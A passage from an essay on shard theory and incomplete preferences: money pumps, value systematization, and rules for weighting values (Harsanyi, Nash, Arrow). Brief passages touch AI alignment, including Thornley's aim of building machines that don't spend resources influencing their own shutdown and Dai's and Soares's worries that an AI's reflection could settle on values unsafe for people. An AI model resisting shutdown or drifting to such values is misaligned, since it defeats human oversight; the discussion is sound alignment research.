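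The result refutes the claim that gaps in an agent's ranking are enough to cause sure losses. Wentworth's worry about unforeseen trades does not undermine this result, because even an agent with complete preferences can miss a gain if it overlooks a possibility altogether.

### Acting as if the gaps were closed

After studying Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The rule may therefore just complete the preferences all at once instead of gradually. He argued that, for many purposes, what an agent does matters more than which other plans it would have found acceptable.

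Thornley grants much of this. An agent that avoids the loss in a money pump acts as if it had filled in the gaps in its preferences. The person who gives up A+ for B and then refuses A behaves like someone who is indifferent between A+ and B and prefers both to A. A utility function that assigns 1 to A+ and B and 0 to A predicts the same behaviour. In any series of trades, an observer can describe the agent as indifferent among the results it might accept and as preferring all of them to the results it rules out.

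But the function that fits one series of trades may not fit the next. Let B+ be the concert with slightly more music, (3, 7.5), which is still unranked against A+. The person may pick B when offered A, A+ and B, and A+ when offered A+, B and B+. To allow both choices, a utility function would have to rate B at least as high as A+, and A+ at least as high as B+. It would then rate B at least as high as B+, although the person always takes B+ over B. Petersen uses the same two sets of options to show that a function which treats A+ and B as tied wrongly predicts that the person will always choose B+ from the second set.

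The difference can even appear within one series of trades. Thornley imagines an agent that exchanges A for B, exchanges B for A, and then refuses to exchange A for B+. His rule allows this because the agent has not ended up with anything worse than what it turned down. An agent with complete preferences would make the first two exchanges only if it were indifferent between A and B, so it would have to accept B+.

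Gaps also affect what an agent will pay for. Suppose a person has an even chance of A or B, depending on whether the friend is free, and someone offers to raise the chance of B for a small fee. A person with a gap can refuse, and can also refuse a similar offer to shift the chances from A to B+. If someone with a utility function would pay nothing to shift the chances either way between A and B, they must value the two about equally, so they would pay at least a little to replace A with B+. Thornley cares about this because he hopes to build machines that won't spend resources on influencing when people shut them down.

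Petersen accepts that an agent can sometimes be forced to act as if it ranked options that it doesn't rank. Suppose the person chooses B over A+, believing the choice is final, and someone unexpectedly offers A. They now have to keep B, although they have no preference between B and A. Petersen calls this trammelling and proves a limit on it. If the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none from different classes, it always remains free to choose at least one option from each class.

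Friendship and music do not generally satisfy the condition for this proof. The evening (7, 6) is better than both A and B at every admissible weight, so it is comparable with each of them, but A and B are not comparable with each other. Once such evenings are on the list, the options no longer fall into separate classes, and the theorem does not guarantee how many of the person's gaps would remain after a long series of surprises.

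Wentworth and Lorell give a designer, or anyone else who can rewrite a short-sighted agent's preferences, a reason to fill in the gaps, but they don't show that an agent that looks ahead and remembers what it turned down has a reason to fill in its own. Thornley and Petersen show that such an agent need not lose anything, though a person who forgets what they turned down last month can still lose half a unit of friendship without noticing. Thornley also concedes that an agent with a gap may have no reason to keep it. If someone gave the agent a preference for A over B, it would then choose A, which is acceptable by its present standards.

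### When the weights move

The defence of gaps assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same, but they change when shards strengthen and weaken with the situation. Suppose the person holds A+ and sits down at the piano, where friendship has a weight of only 0.4. They now strictly prefer B and would even pay to swap A+ for it. Later, at the friend's house, where the weight is 0.6, they prefer A to B, so they swap again and end up with A.

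The person wanted each exchange when they made it, but they have lost half a unit of friendship, which is a loss under both sets of weights. This is not a money pump in Gustafsson's sense, because their preferences changed along the way. Under Thornley's rule, they would refuse A at the friend's house and avoid the loss. But they would then be acting against their preference at that moment, and his proof that this never happens doesn't apply here.

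The person could foresee the problem while away from both the friend and the piano. A fixed weight of either 0.45 or 0.55 in both places would prevent the loss. At 0.45 they would exchange A+ for B and stop there, and at 0.55 they would keep A+. They could also prevent the loss by deciding, before either visit, to stick with whichever evening they choose first.

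## Would shards, on reflection, settle on one utility function?

A person who knows that their weights will shift between the piano and the friend's house can avoid a loss by fixing one weight in advance. Alex Turner expects many minds made of shards to do something similar and, with enough time and ability to change themselves, to end up close to maximising expected utility. He calls this a mild claim because he regards a utility function as a yardstick that an agent makes for its own use.

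### Dogs and diamonds

Turner imagines an agent with one shard that cares about dogs and another that cares about diamonds, each active in certain situations. Sometimes the dog shard activates when the agent should be working, and the agent daydreams about dogs. As a result, it ends up with fewer dogs as well as fewer diamonds, so both shards would bid for a plan to stop the daydreaming. Turner concludes that the shards will move towards a way of making decisions in which they no longer interfere with each other.

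This argument gives the agent a reason to stop wasting opportunities, but it doesn't determine the exchange rate between dogs and diamonds. Suppose the daydreaming agent gets 5 units of each, and with better habits could get any two amounts whose squares add up to 100. A weight of about 0.43 on dogs, with the rest on diamonds, makes 6 dogs and 8 diamonds the best result available, while a weight of about 0.57 makes 8 dogs and 6 diamonds the best. Both results give the agent more of each than daydreaming does. Any weight on dogs from about 0.37 to 0.63 leads to at least 5 units of each, so both shards have reason to prefer any function in this range to the daydreaming. If the agent settles on 0.57, it has created that exchange rate rather than discovered it.

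Turner adds that the shards would judge a proposed utility function by the values they already have, and bid against one whose foreseeable results they dislike. His example is a universe tiled half with minimal dogs and half with minimal diamonds, meaning the smallest things that would still count as dogs or diamonds. This outcome might score highest under a function that simply adds up dogs and diamonds, but a shard that grew out of looking after real dogs would not favour it. Turner also expects the agent to work out its trade-offs mainly for situations it is likely to meet, because working them out for strange ones would take a lot of effort.

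Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI safety, asked why the process would stop there. If the agent adopted an explicit utility function that fully represented both values, the shards would never interfere with each other again, even in unforeseen situations. The agent could also merge more easily with similar agents. Dai thought this outcome was the best guess about advanced AI, though he did not claim it was inevitable. He also asked what would happen if the shards, which may not be very clever individually, mistakenly picked a bad function, or if competition forced AI systems to become maximisers before they were ready. A function that suited an AI's shards might also fail to suit people.

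Dai's reason for wanting a complete function applies most strongly in unfamiliar situations, where the shards may make no definite bids and the agent would have to invent a rate. Turner's safeguard is also weakest there, because it works only on results the agent foresees. Turner has conceded that shard theory has a substantial gap between a baby's simple shards and shards that can negotiate. But an agent that looks ahead and remembers what it turned down can avoid sure losses without a complete ranking, so Dai's function is not the only way to prevent the daydreaming.

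Even full maximisation need not mean getting as many dogs as possible. The forum writer Thane Ruthenis considers an ice-cream shard whose strength stops growing at 1,000 ice creams. An agent that treated this as a limit would not want more, but it might still try to maximise its chance of keeping the 1,000.

### Replacing many values with a simpler one

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks that reflection can change a person's values much more than Turner's example suggests. In *Value systematization* (2023), he describes how an agent may come to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. The agent has to balance the simplicity of the new value against preserving its existing values and goals (which Ngo calls conservatism), much as scientists have to balance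 a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data.

Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Someone who starts with similar moral intuitions to other people comes to care mainly about maximising welfare. They may have valued honesty for its own sake, but they now conclude that it matters only as a means, and start lying whenever a lie is useful. In terms of shards, Ngo says, negotiation can produce coalitions that leave some shards with "almost no power". People who care more about conservatism make smaller changes, such as extending their concern for those around them to a wider circle. In some areas people hardly systematise at all. For example, few feel a need to derive their taste in food from a principle.

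In this process, an agent can drop a value because it is hard to fit in, even if it was never weak. Ngo imagines an agent that brings all but one of its values under a single principle. The remaining value accounts for a large share of the complexity of the agent's values, so dropping it simplifies them a great deal. If a person brought friendship, loyalty and kindness under a general concern for people's welfare, the love of music might be the value left over. Whether the person kept it would then depend on how easily it fits the principle, rather than on how much music they would once have given up for an evening with a friend.

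The honesty shard seems to have little reason to bid for any of this. If the agent foresaw that it would become a habitual liar, Turner's safeguard should apply and the shard should bid against the change. One commenter on Ngo's post objected that utilitarianism was at best an "attempted" systematisation, because it gives up far too much for simplicity. Another argued that a written principle only describes a person's values and leaves them unchanged, so someone who follows the principle against those values will probably feel bad. If so, the honesty shard keeps bidding after the person converts to utilitarianism, and the resulting utility function describes the theory more accurately than it describes the person.

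### Does a person with conflicting rules already maximise a sum?

Ruthenis raised a related objection in the discussion of *Value systematization*. Suppose an agent values X, Y and Z for their own sake, and W is a simple principle that generates all of them. The agent might use W as a shortcut when it has to plan quickly, but it has no reason to start valuing W instead. To do that, it would have to like simplicity enough to override X, Y and Z, and Ruthenis pointed out that the simplest option would be to have no values.

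Ngo answered that a person's existing values are often not well defined. Someone with two moral rules has no procedure for cases where the rules conflict, and systematising provides one. Ruthenis replied that people in such cases hesitate but then choose one option. Ruthenis would model such a person as having two utility functions, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and maximising *u*₁ + *u*₂. One option will almost surely have the higher total, so in this model the person already has a way to decide.

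Ngo thought this was wrong about deontologists, who hold that certain acts are right or wrong in themselves and reject the idea of maximising. Their rules can also support contradictory answers. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one person, either by pulling a lever to divert the trolley or by pushing someone onto the tracks to stop it. A deontologist may say that pulling the lever is right and pushing the person is wrong, but also that using a lever is morally no different from using one's own hands.

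Ruthenis then suggested a way to turn any rule into a utility function. A rule such as "don't kill" makes some actions likely and others unlikely. The softmax is a standard formula that turns scores into probabilities, and running it backwards recovers scores from the rule's probabilities. The difference between two actions' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Ngo replied that this only shifts the problem to choosing the probabilities, and that when two rules clash, the answer depends very sensitively on that choice.

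A small change in one rule's probabilities can change which option wins. For example, a person has promised to visit a friend this evening, but an aunt has given them a ticket to a concert at the same time. They have one rule about keeping promises and another about not wasting gifts. If the promise rule gives the visit a probability of 90% and the concert 10%, the visit leads under that rule by ln 9, or about 2.2, in log-odds. If the gift rule gives the concert 95%, the concert leads under that rule by ln 19, or about 2.9, and so wins overall. If the promise rule had given the visit 97%, the visit's lead would have been about 3.5 and it would have won. When the rules don't conflict, an observer would have to watch many promises to tell a 90% rule from a 97% one.

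Ngo's argument is the stronger one. Someone can make every choice they face without maximising any fixed sum, as the person with the friend and the piano does. But his reply also counts against the idea that systematising leads to the right answer. If the old rules left a case open, a principle that settles it adds something to them, and a different principle might have settled it the other way.

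One commenter thought that people could do without a principle and instead add exceptions, such as "in this situation, rule X wins over rule Y". Chess players improve similarly, by learning more and more specific exceptions to the rules they started with. But another commenter pointed out that chess has a correct overall aim, winning the game, which determines which exceptions are good. People who add exceptions to their rules about friendship and music have no comparable aim to check them against.

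Ngo and Ruthenis discussed whether reflection reveals a person's values or changes them, using the example of someone who wants a particular gear in a machine to keep turning. When asked what they would want if an identical gear took its place, the person realises that they care about whichever gear moves the piston. Ruthenis thinks they have learned what they valued all along, because people cannot inspect their values directly and have to infer them. Ngo thinks the value itself may have changed, because if the gear constantly loses atoms and gains new ones, "the gear that moves the piston" is a simpler thing to care about than "this gear".

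Both readings fit what the person says, but they differ on whether reflecting in a different order could change the result. Someone who is discovering an exchange rate should arrive at the same one in any order, as long as the reasoning is sound.

### Compiling shards into explicit values

*Value Formation*, Ruthenis's earlier account, implies that the outcome of reflection depends on the route it takes. It describes a mind whose planning ability develops after its shards. The planner has no direct access to what the shards are for, so it tries to infer each shard's goal from when the shard fires and what that brings about. It then combines these goals into a shorter list, a process Ruthenis calls value compilation. For example, a vain person who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows may conclude that they really value signs of high status. They would then happily exchange the cars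 and pillows for yachts and champagne, although this would have made no sense to them as a child.

Some goals, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion about commas, have nothing to do with each other, and the planner lists both. When goals compete, the planner can infer the trade-off from how strongly each shard pushes for its goal. This looks more like discovery, because the strengths existed before anyone reflected on them. But Ruthenis doesn't assume that the strengths share a scale. One shard's might run from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, so the first would always lose. The planner can learn from this how the agent has been acting, but on reflection the agent might not agree that the second goal always matters more. Ruthenis also admits to having found no compact general account of how such conflicts get resolved.

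Compilation may still partly satisfy a shard that keeps losing. If a wish to smoke always loses to concern for health, the planner can break the wish down into wanting to relax and wanting to feel cool, and perhaps satisfy both with a stylish fidget toy. In the discussion with Ngo, Ruthenis added that an agent can safely delete a value that would always be outvoted. A psychopath who loves money and power might delete the slight thrill that public murder would bring. This changes none of the agent's choices, as long as the agent is right that the value would never have won.

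Other choices in the process do change the result. A person who is afraid of spiders can treat the fear as an unwanted reflex and try to get rid of it, or treat it as a value and conclude that they dislike spiders. Someone with strict moral habits can treat the habits as values and become a deontologist, or treat them as rules of thumb for making people happy and become a utilitarian. Ruthenis considers both ways of interpreting a shard valid.

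The result also depends on the order of events. Suppose someone enjoys looking at spiders, enjoys reading about their biology and wants to run away when one is near, and all three shards are equally strong. In a country with few spiders, the fear is almost never triggered, so the person compiles the other two shards into "I like spiders". After moving to a country full of spiders, they may suppress the fear, or decide that they like spiders from a distance. If they had grown up there, they might have had mixed feelings about spiders in general. The shards were equally strong in both cases, so their strengths alone can't determine how much weight the fear ends up with.

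Ruthenis isn't troubled that reflection could lead a person to different results, because each should still fairly represent what the person wants. The worry is greater for an AI, since perhaps only some of the results would be safe. The claim about people is plausible for spiders, but it implies that a person's shards don't already contain a single set of exchange rates.

Shards may also interfere with the compiling. One might block any line of thought that ends in hating one's friends, and another might stop the process early, even if decisions end up less coherent. Ruthenis thinks this is how people become deontologists. Shards that can interfere have an advantage, so friendship might end up with more weight than music because it is better at blocking unwelcome conclusions.

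By the time of the exchange with Ngo, Ruthenis had come to prefer a simpler explanation. Someone who loves Alice and Bob and has to plan for a whole country will find it useful to aim at general prosperity. An ideal agent would remember that it wanted prosperity for Alice and Bob's sake, but people forget this and come to value prosperity for itself. On this account, the shards that care about Alice and Bob have good reason to accept general prosperity as a means to their own goals, but no reason to let it replace them.

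### Conflicts that could go either way

Nate Soares doubts that anyone can tell in advance where reflection will lead. He criticised a proposal by Turner for training an AI to value diamonds, arguing that even if training produced a diamond shard, the AI would have many others, including some concerned with its own thinking. He thought that what the shards became on reflection would depend heavily on how the AI resolved its internal conflicts.

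His main example is that most people probably couldn't bring themselves to murder a hundred thousand people one after another, but people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might resolve it by deciding to care about distant people as much as about those in front of them, or by deciding that people in front of them deserve no more concern than distant ones get now. The second decision would remove most of the person's kindness.

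Soares also denies that the stronger feeling has to prevail. A person may greatly enjoy mocking their opponents and feel only faint unease about it, but give it up after thinking it over. This is a problem for any account in which the planner's trade-offs are based on the strength of the shards, since reflection may overturn those strengths.

These examples show that the outcome of reflection depends on the route in some cases but not in others. They don't show how common each kind of case is. Some conflicts probably end the same way whatever the route. Turner's agent, for example, would surely stop daydreaming. The choice between the friend and the concert looks more like Soares's cases, since the person could settle on any admissible weight.

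### A coalition with its earlier selves

In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo later gave the old values more power to resist. He treats an agent's goals as subagents that pursue their own interests and bargain with a further goal, systematising. The result depends heavily on where the agent starts. Simple early goals can lock in some influence before more sophisticated ones appear, just as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does. One very simple value takes over completely only if the goal of systematising has overwhelming bargaining power.

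Nothing forces a later self to honour a bargain its earlier self made. Ngo tentatively answers that someone who breaks their past self's commitments can hardly expect their future self to keep the ones they make now, so all of a person's selves benefit from a habit of loyalty to each other. Keeping an old promise also usually requires little sacrifice from someone who has since become cleverer and richer. But some goals can't survive in their original form. A medieval believer whose main goal is to reach heaven has to abandon or adapt it if they later conclude that there is no heaven.

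Ngo calls all of this speculative and grants that the simpler a goal is, the less plausible it is to treat it as a self-interested agent. That is a serious limitation here, because most shards are supposed to be very simple. Turner and Pope estimated that most are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is.

Ngo has since argued that such a coalition might do better to agree on a procedure for making decisions than on a utility function. The parties can't foresee every situation when they strike the bargain, and if the function depends on how much each reports caring, each has a reason to exaggerate. Critics answer that if a bargain can't be improved for one party without making another worse off, it also maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, as (6, 8) and (8, 6) each did for dogs and diamonds. Ngo replies that this assumes an idealised bargain, in which nobody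 lies or backs out. Even if the critics are right, a procedure could still reach a different bargain, with different weights, in each new situation.

Ngo is still pursuing the idea. His page for the MATS research mentoring programme, *Richard Ngo*, lists a project on past, present and future selves as players in a mixed-motive game, where their interests partly agree and partly conflict. The person who settles on a weight of 0.55 before visiting the piano is in such a game, because once they sit down to play, they would rather have settled on 0.45 and gone to the concert.

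## How could the weights between shards be set?

A person who decides to fix one weight before visiting the friend or the piano still has to choose the number. Economists have the same problem when they combine many people's preferences into one ranking for society. They usually start with Harsanyi's theorem, which also applies to a single person if shards take the place of members of society.

### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

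The theorem has three conditions:

- Each shard ranks all options, including gambles, in a way that satisfies the expected-utility axioms.
- The person as a whole satisfies them too.
- The person respects unanimity. If every shard likes one option at least as much as another, so does the person, and if some shard also likes it more, the person prefers it.

The person's utility is then a weighted sum of the shards' utilities, with every weight above zero. For friendship and music, the reasoning goes like this:

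1. If two options have the same friendship score and the same music score, each shard likes them equally, so the person must be indifferent between them. The person's utility therefore depends only on the two scores.
2. An even gamble between two options gives each shard the average of its two scores. The person's utility for the gamble must also be the average of their utilities for the two options.
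3. This rules out a curve. If the person gave less and less credit for each further point of music, they would prefer a sure score of 5 to an even gamble between 0 and 10, although the music shard likes the two equally. Each point must therefore always add the same amount, which is its weight.
4. A gain for one shard that costs the other nothing has to be an improvement, so both weights are above zero.

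A shard's own score can still have diminishing returns. For example, the music shard's score for ten songs may be less than twice its score for five. But the person can't discount the scores further when adding them up.

The theorem doesn't show that a person has a settled exchange rate, because its second condition requires complete preferences. A person whose preferences have gaps has a set of weighted sums instead of one. Even when preferences are complete, Harsanyi shows that weights exist but doesn't identify them, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Someone who gives friendship a weight of 0.9 and someone who gives it 0.1 both meet all three conditions.

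The conditions need not hold exactly, because *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of unanimity still lead to something close to a weighted sum. Differences in belief are a bigger problem. Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that when the members of a group disagree about probabilities as well as tastes, the group cannot in general both respect unanimity and maximise expected utility. This may be less of a problem for shards than for people, because in shard theory they all draw on one world model. The problem would return if the friendship shard also made the person too optimistic about how the evening with the friend would go.

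Ruth Chang criticises unanimity because she thinks that adding pleasure to a life can make it worse by unbalancing it, even if the life loses nothing in any other respect. Hedden and Muñoz (2023) reply in *Dimensions of value* that balance would then be another respect in which lives can be good or bad. Suppose one life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 and 50. If we score balance at minus twice the gap between pleasure and meaning, the lives become (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100), and the second is no longer at least as good as the first in every respect.

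This reply works less well for shards. A philosopher can add a dimension of value whenever a case needs one, but a shard for balance must have formed from past rewards. If a person has no such shard and still wants a balanced life, their preferences are not a sum of their shards' values.

### Three rules for one choice

Suppose the person has to choose among three evenings. P = (10, 1) is almost entirely about the friend, Q = (5, 5) is the chamber music at the friend's house from an earlier example, and R = (1, 8) is almost entirely about music. If all weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are admissible, no evening ranks above another, so any rule that picks one adds something to the person's values.

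The simplest rule adds the two scores. Another multiplies them, as in John Nash's 1950 solution to how two parties should divide the gains from a bargain. A range rule first rescales each shard's scores so that the worst option on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds them.

| Rule | P | Q | R | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 10 | 9 | P |
| Sum, music scores doubled | 12 | 15 | 17 | R |
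| Product | 10 | 25 | 8 | Q |
| Product, music scores doubled | 20 | 50 | 16 | Q |
| Product, 4 added to each music score | 50 | 45 | 12 | P |
| Range | 1 | 1.02 | 1 | Q |
| Range, with S = (0, 16) on the list | 1 | 0.77 | 0.57 | P, tied with S |

Doubling the music scores doesn't change the music shard's preferences, but it changes the option with the highest sum from P to R. The plain sum is itself a choice of weights, 0.5 for each shard on the original scales, and doubling the music scores has the same effect as lowering friendship's weight to a third. Q has the highest sum only if friendship's weight is between 3/7 and 4/9, or about 0.43 to 0.44. To use a sum, the person has to know how a point of friendship compares with a point of music, which is the exchange rate they were looking for.

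The product avoids this problem, because doubling one shard's scores doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. But the order does depend on where each scale has its zero. In a negotiation, the natural zero is what each party gets if the talks fail. It is less clear what failure would mean for shards. Perhaps the person can't decide and spends a silent evening at home, which scores zero for both shards. Suppose they would instead have to listen to a neighbour's drilling, which is four points worse for music than silence. Measured from this new zero, every evening scores four points higher for music. The rule then picks P, which gives the music shard less because it has more to lose if the talks fail.

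The product also conflicts with Harsanyi's conditions. An even gamble between P and R gives the shards 5.5 and 4.5 on average, and the product of these averages is 24.75. The rule therefore rates the gamble far above both P and R. No expected-utility function can do this, because the gamble always ends in either P or R. If we instead average the products for P and R, the gamble scores only 9. A sure evening of (4, 4) then scores higher, at 16, although both shards prefer the gamble.

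Under the range rule, doubling the music scores or adding 4 to them has no effect, but changing the list of options can. Adding S, an all-night festival without the friend, stretches the range of music scores from 7 points to 15, so each point of music counts for less than half of what it did before. The range of friendship scores grows only from 9 points to 10. As a result, P overtakes Q, although neither evening has changed. In effect, the range rule is a weighted sum, and adding the festival raises friendship's weight from about 0.44 to 0.6.

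Peitler and Schlag think such context can be relevant. They take an example from the economist David Pearce, in which four kindergarten children prefer *x* to *y* and a fifth prefers *y*. Under *x*, the four each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but the fifth dies of an illness that would be cured under *y*. The children's rankings of *x* and *y* don't show how unequal the stakes are. If we also consider outcomes in which one of the other four dies, we can see how little the extra toy matters to each of them.

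They prove that two versions of the range rule each follow from a set of plausible axioms, provided there are enough possible alternatives. One version takes the range from the options currently available, so P and Q can swap places when the festival is announced. The other takes it from everything possible in the setting, so if S was always possible, P was ahead of Q from the start. This version is more stable, but the person has to decide what counts as possible. If they can imagine an even better festival, each point of music counts for less again.

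Both versions also treat everyone alike, so swapping two people's preferences doesn't change the result. This impartiality is reasonable between people but hard to defend between shards, because an opinion about commas would get the same range, from 0 to 1, as a friendship.

### When shards can only rank

A person might be unable to score the evenings at all, and know only which is better for friendship and which is better for music. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, first published in 1950, shows how little a rule can do with rankings alone. Suppose a rule has to combine the rankings that two or more shards give to at least three options, whatever those rankings are. It cannot meet all of these conditions:

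- The overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- If every shard prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* ranks above *y* overall.
- How *x* and *y* rank overall depends only on how the shards rank *x* and *y*. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a shard whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.

Within one person, a dictator would be a value that trumps all the others.

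Majority rule among shards shows how the conditions can fail together. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge options by many criteria can be expected to have circular preferences. In his experiment, 62 college students compared three imaginary candidates for marriage:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
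| X | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| Y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| Z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. Seventeen students had these cyclic preferences, and none had the opposite cycle. If all 62 students had answered at random, about 15 would have had cyclic preferences, so 17 is not a surprising number. But the chance that 17 random cycles would all run in the same direction is about one in 65,000. May concluded that these students preferred whichever option was better on most of the criteria.

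May also argued that in many economic situations, utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately. The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim, because the other 45 students put the candidates in a consistent order, and 21 of them ranked the candidates by intelligence. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, note that the experiment was informal and the choices hypothetical. They add that people can trade one criterion against another, and are more inclined to do so when they realise that their choices form a cycle.

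Cycles can occur even when a larger majority is required. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider someone who compares options on twelve equally important criteria and prefers one option to another if it is better on at least eleven. With twelve options, this rule can still produce a cycle.

Arrow's problem arises even for a person with only one set of shards, if they want to use the same rule for all their choices. His theorem is about rules that work for every possible set of rankings. A person with shards for friendship, music and food faces many different evenings, and for any pattern of rankings there could be three evenings that produce it. One response is to give up independence, as the range rule does when it is based on everything possible. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls imposing independence on ethical methods of combining preferences "an unfortunate idea".

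Commensurability would avoid the impossibility more directly. If friendship and music had a common unit, the person could add up how much better one evening is for each, and the sums would give a complete and transitive ranking without a dictator. Peitler and Schlag prove that a similar impossibility remains if each shard has only its own expected-utility scale, because nothing determines how units on different scales compare.

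Whether incommensurability helps or hurts therefore depends on what it means. If it means that two values lack a common scale, a person cannot avoid Arrow's theorem by summing them. If it means that some options cannot be ranked against each other, the overall ranking is incomplete, and Arrow's theorem requires a complete one. A person could then rank one evening above another only when no shard ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. This rule is transitive and has no dictator, but it leaves P, Q and R unranked against each other.

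Leaving some options unranked can avoid a dictator only if rankings aren't required to have a best or a worst option. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) reports a theorem by Pini and colleagues about rankings that may leave options unranked but must have a best or a worst one. With three or more options, any rule for combining such rankings that meets Arrow's other conditions has a dictator.

Gaps can also occur within a single dimension of value. In an example from Hedden and Muñoz, a family trip to the beach is cheaper than brunch with friends, and the two are incommensurable in every other respect. It seems natural to let the price decide, since the trip isn't worse in any way. But this reasoning can lead to a cycle. Suppose three siblings could each become a professor or a journalist, neither career is better than the other, and "professor+" is a slightly better professorship that is still unranked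 against journalism:

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest | journalist | professor+ | professor |
| Middle | professor | journalist | professor+ |
| Youngest | professor+ | professor | journalist |

Plan 1 is better than Plan 2 for the youngest sibling and not worse for the others. In the same way, Plan 2 beats Plan 3 because of the eldest, and Plan 3 beats Plan 1 because of the middle sibling. Hedden and Muñoz conclude that when two options cannot be ranked in one respect, this can count against either being better overall. So when one of a person's shards cannot rank two plans, the choice can't simply be left to the other shards.

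### What people consider a good compromise

The worked example might suggest choosing the rule whose results people find most acceptable. Moore, Choi and Levine tested this for groups of people in *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024). Participants imagined a health department considering three proposals, each of which would help three equally large groups to different degrees, and chose the "best compromise". The benefits were lower costs, shorter waits, shorter journeys or longer lives.

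One scenario gave the groups these reductions, in dollars, in the average cost of a medical visit:

| | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal one | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours proposal two and the product favours proposal three. When the rules disagreed like this, participants who saw only the numbers followed the product in 54% of answers and the sum in 17%. Other participants also saw charts that showed each proposal as an area, which corresponds to the sum, or as a volume, which corresponds to the product. With charts, participants followed the product in between 67% and 76% of answers. The figure was highest among those who saw only the area chart, although Moore and colleagues had expected that chart to favour the sum.

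The answers given without charts are harder to interpret. Even when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of these answers were for that proposal, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. With charts, the figure was 64% to 76%.

Participants also preferred the product to a sum with a penalty for inequality, however large the penalty, and to a rule based only on the worst-off group. But the results don't show that people multiply in their heads, and Moore and colleagues don't claim that they do. The product's advantage depends on where zero is set, as it did in the evenings example. If every group in the scenario above received another 100 dollars, proposal two would have the larger product, about 4.08 million against 3.44 million. Asking for a "compromise" rather than the best proposal may have encouraged participants to choose an even split.

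Moore and colleagues note that the same formulas could combine values within one person, such as a craving for a burger and concern for animals, although the assumptions behind them may not carry over. In a group, someone who gets almost nothing can complain that other people's gains don't make up for it. But if a person's music shard gets almost nothing and their friendship shard gets a lot, the same person misses the music and enjoys the friendship. An even split is therefore harder to defend as fair to shards, although the person may want one for other reasons.

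The choice of rule may also matter less often than these scenarios suggest, because Moore and colleagues selected scenarios that would make the rules disagree. They also applied both rules to Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values for and against actions such as lying to protect a friend. The rules gave different verdicts in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%. This estimate is rough because it depends on how they turned the dataset's ratings into utilities.

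### Finding a weight or committing to one

Engineers who need weights often choose them by trial and error. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* describes how self-driving cars select a path by minimising a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. The engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the numbers express a defensible ethical judgement. In a study of donor liver allocation, Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies that differed in their effects on deaths, regional equality and how far the organs had to travel. The simulations showed which policies were worse than another on every measure, and the researchers left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

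A person could do something similar by imagining a year of evenings at a weight of 0.45 and another at 0.55. This could reveal consequences they hadn't expected, such as losing touch with the friend. But if both years seem acceptable, the person can prefer one only by comparing more friendship with more music, which is the original question on a larger scale.

Chang suggests another way to settle hard choices. When a person's reasons don't favour either option, they can commit to one and thereby give themselves a new reason for it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* agrees that people can often form a preference they lacked by deliberating, without learning new facts. Its main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Tossing a coin seems inappropriate for him, though it would be fine for someone choosing between holidays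 in Lisbon and Barcelona.

Committing to a weight settles more than committing to an option, because the weight also ranks other options. If the person commits to Q and wants a weighted sum to explain the choice, friendship's weight must be between about 0.43 and 0.44. Any weight in that range also ranks the concert, B = (3, 7), above the evening with the friend, A = (8, 2). If they commit to A instead, the weight must be at least 0.5, which ranks P above Q. They can choose Q one week and A another without going against their values, but no single weight supports both choices.

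A person's existing values limit what they can justify by committing to it. For example, a weight of 0.9 would rank A above (7, 6), which is better than A at every admissible weight. But every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 remains open, so it might still seem too easy to create reasons in this way.

There is a better case for keeping the weight fixed once it is chosen. A fixed weight protects the person from the loss they would suffer by swapping evenings once at the piano and again at the friend's house. Hedden and Muñoz's working hypothesis, Dimensionalism, gives a further reason. It holds that how two things compare overall depends only on how they compare in each relevant respect. If the scores of A and B don't change from one place to the other, sitting down at the piano can't make B the better evening. Hedden and Muñoz discuss a possible counterexample, in which simplicity counts for more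 in theories of physics than in theories of ecology. They would first look for a deeper respect that explains the difference. The person at the piano could do the same, and might find that playing had reminded them of something about music that the scores left out.

If they find nothing of the kind, they may still wish they had chosen a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.55. Someone who miscalculated a true exchange rate should simply correct it, but a person who made a commitment has no mistake to correct and has to decide whether the earlier choice still binds them.

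## Can enough small goods outweigh a great one?

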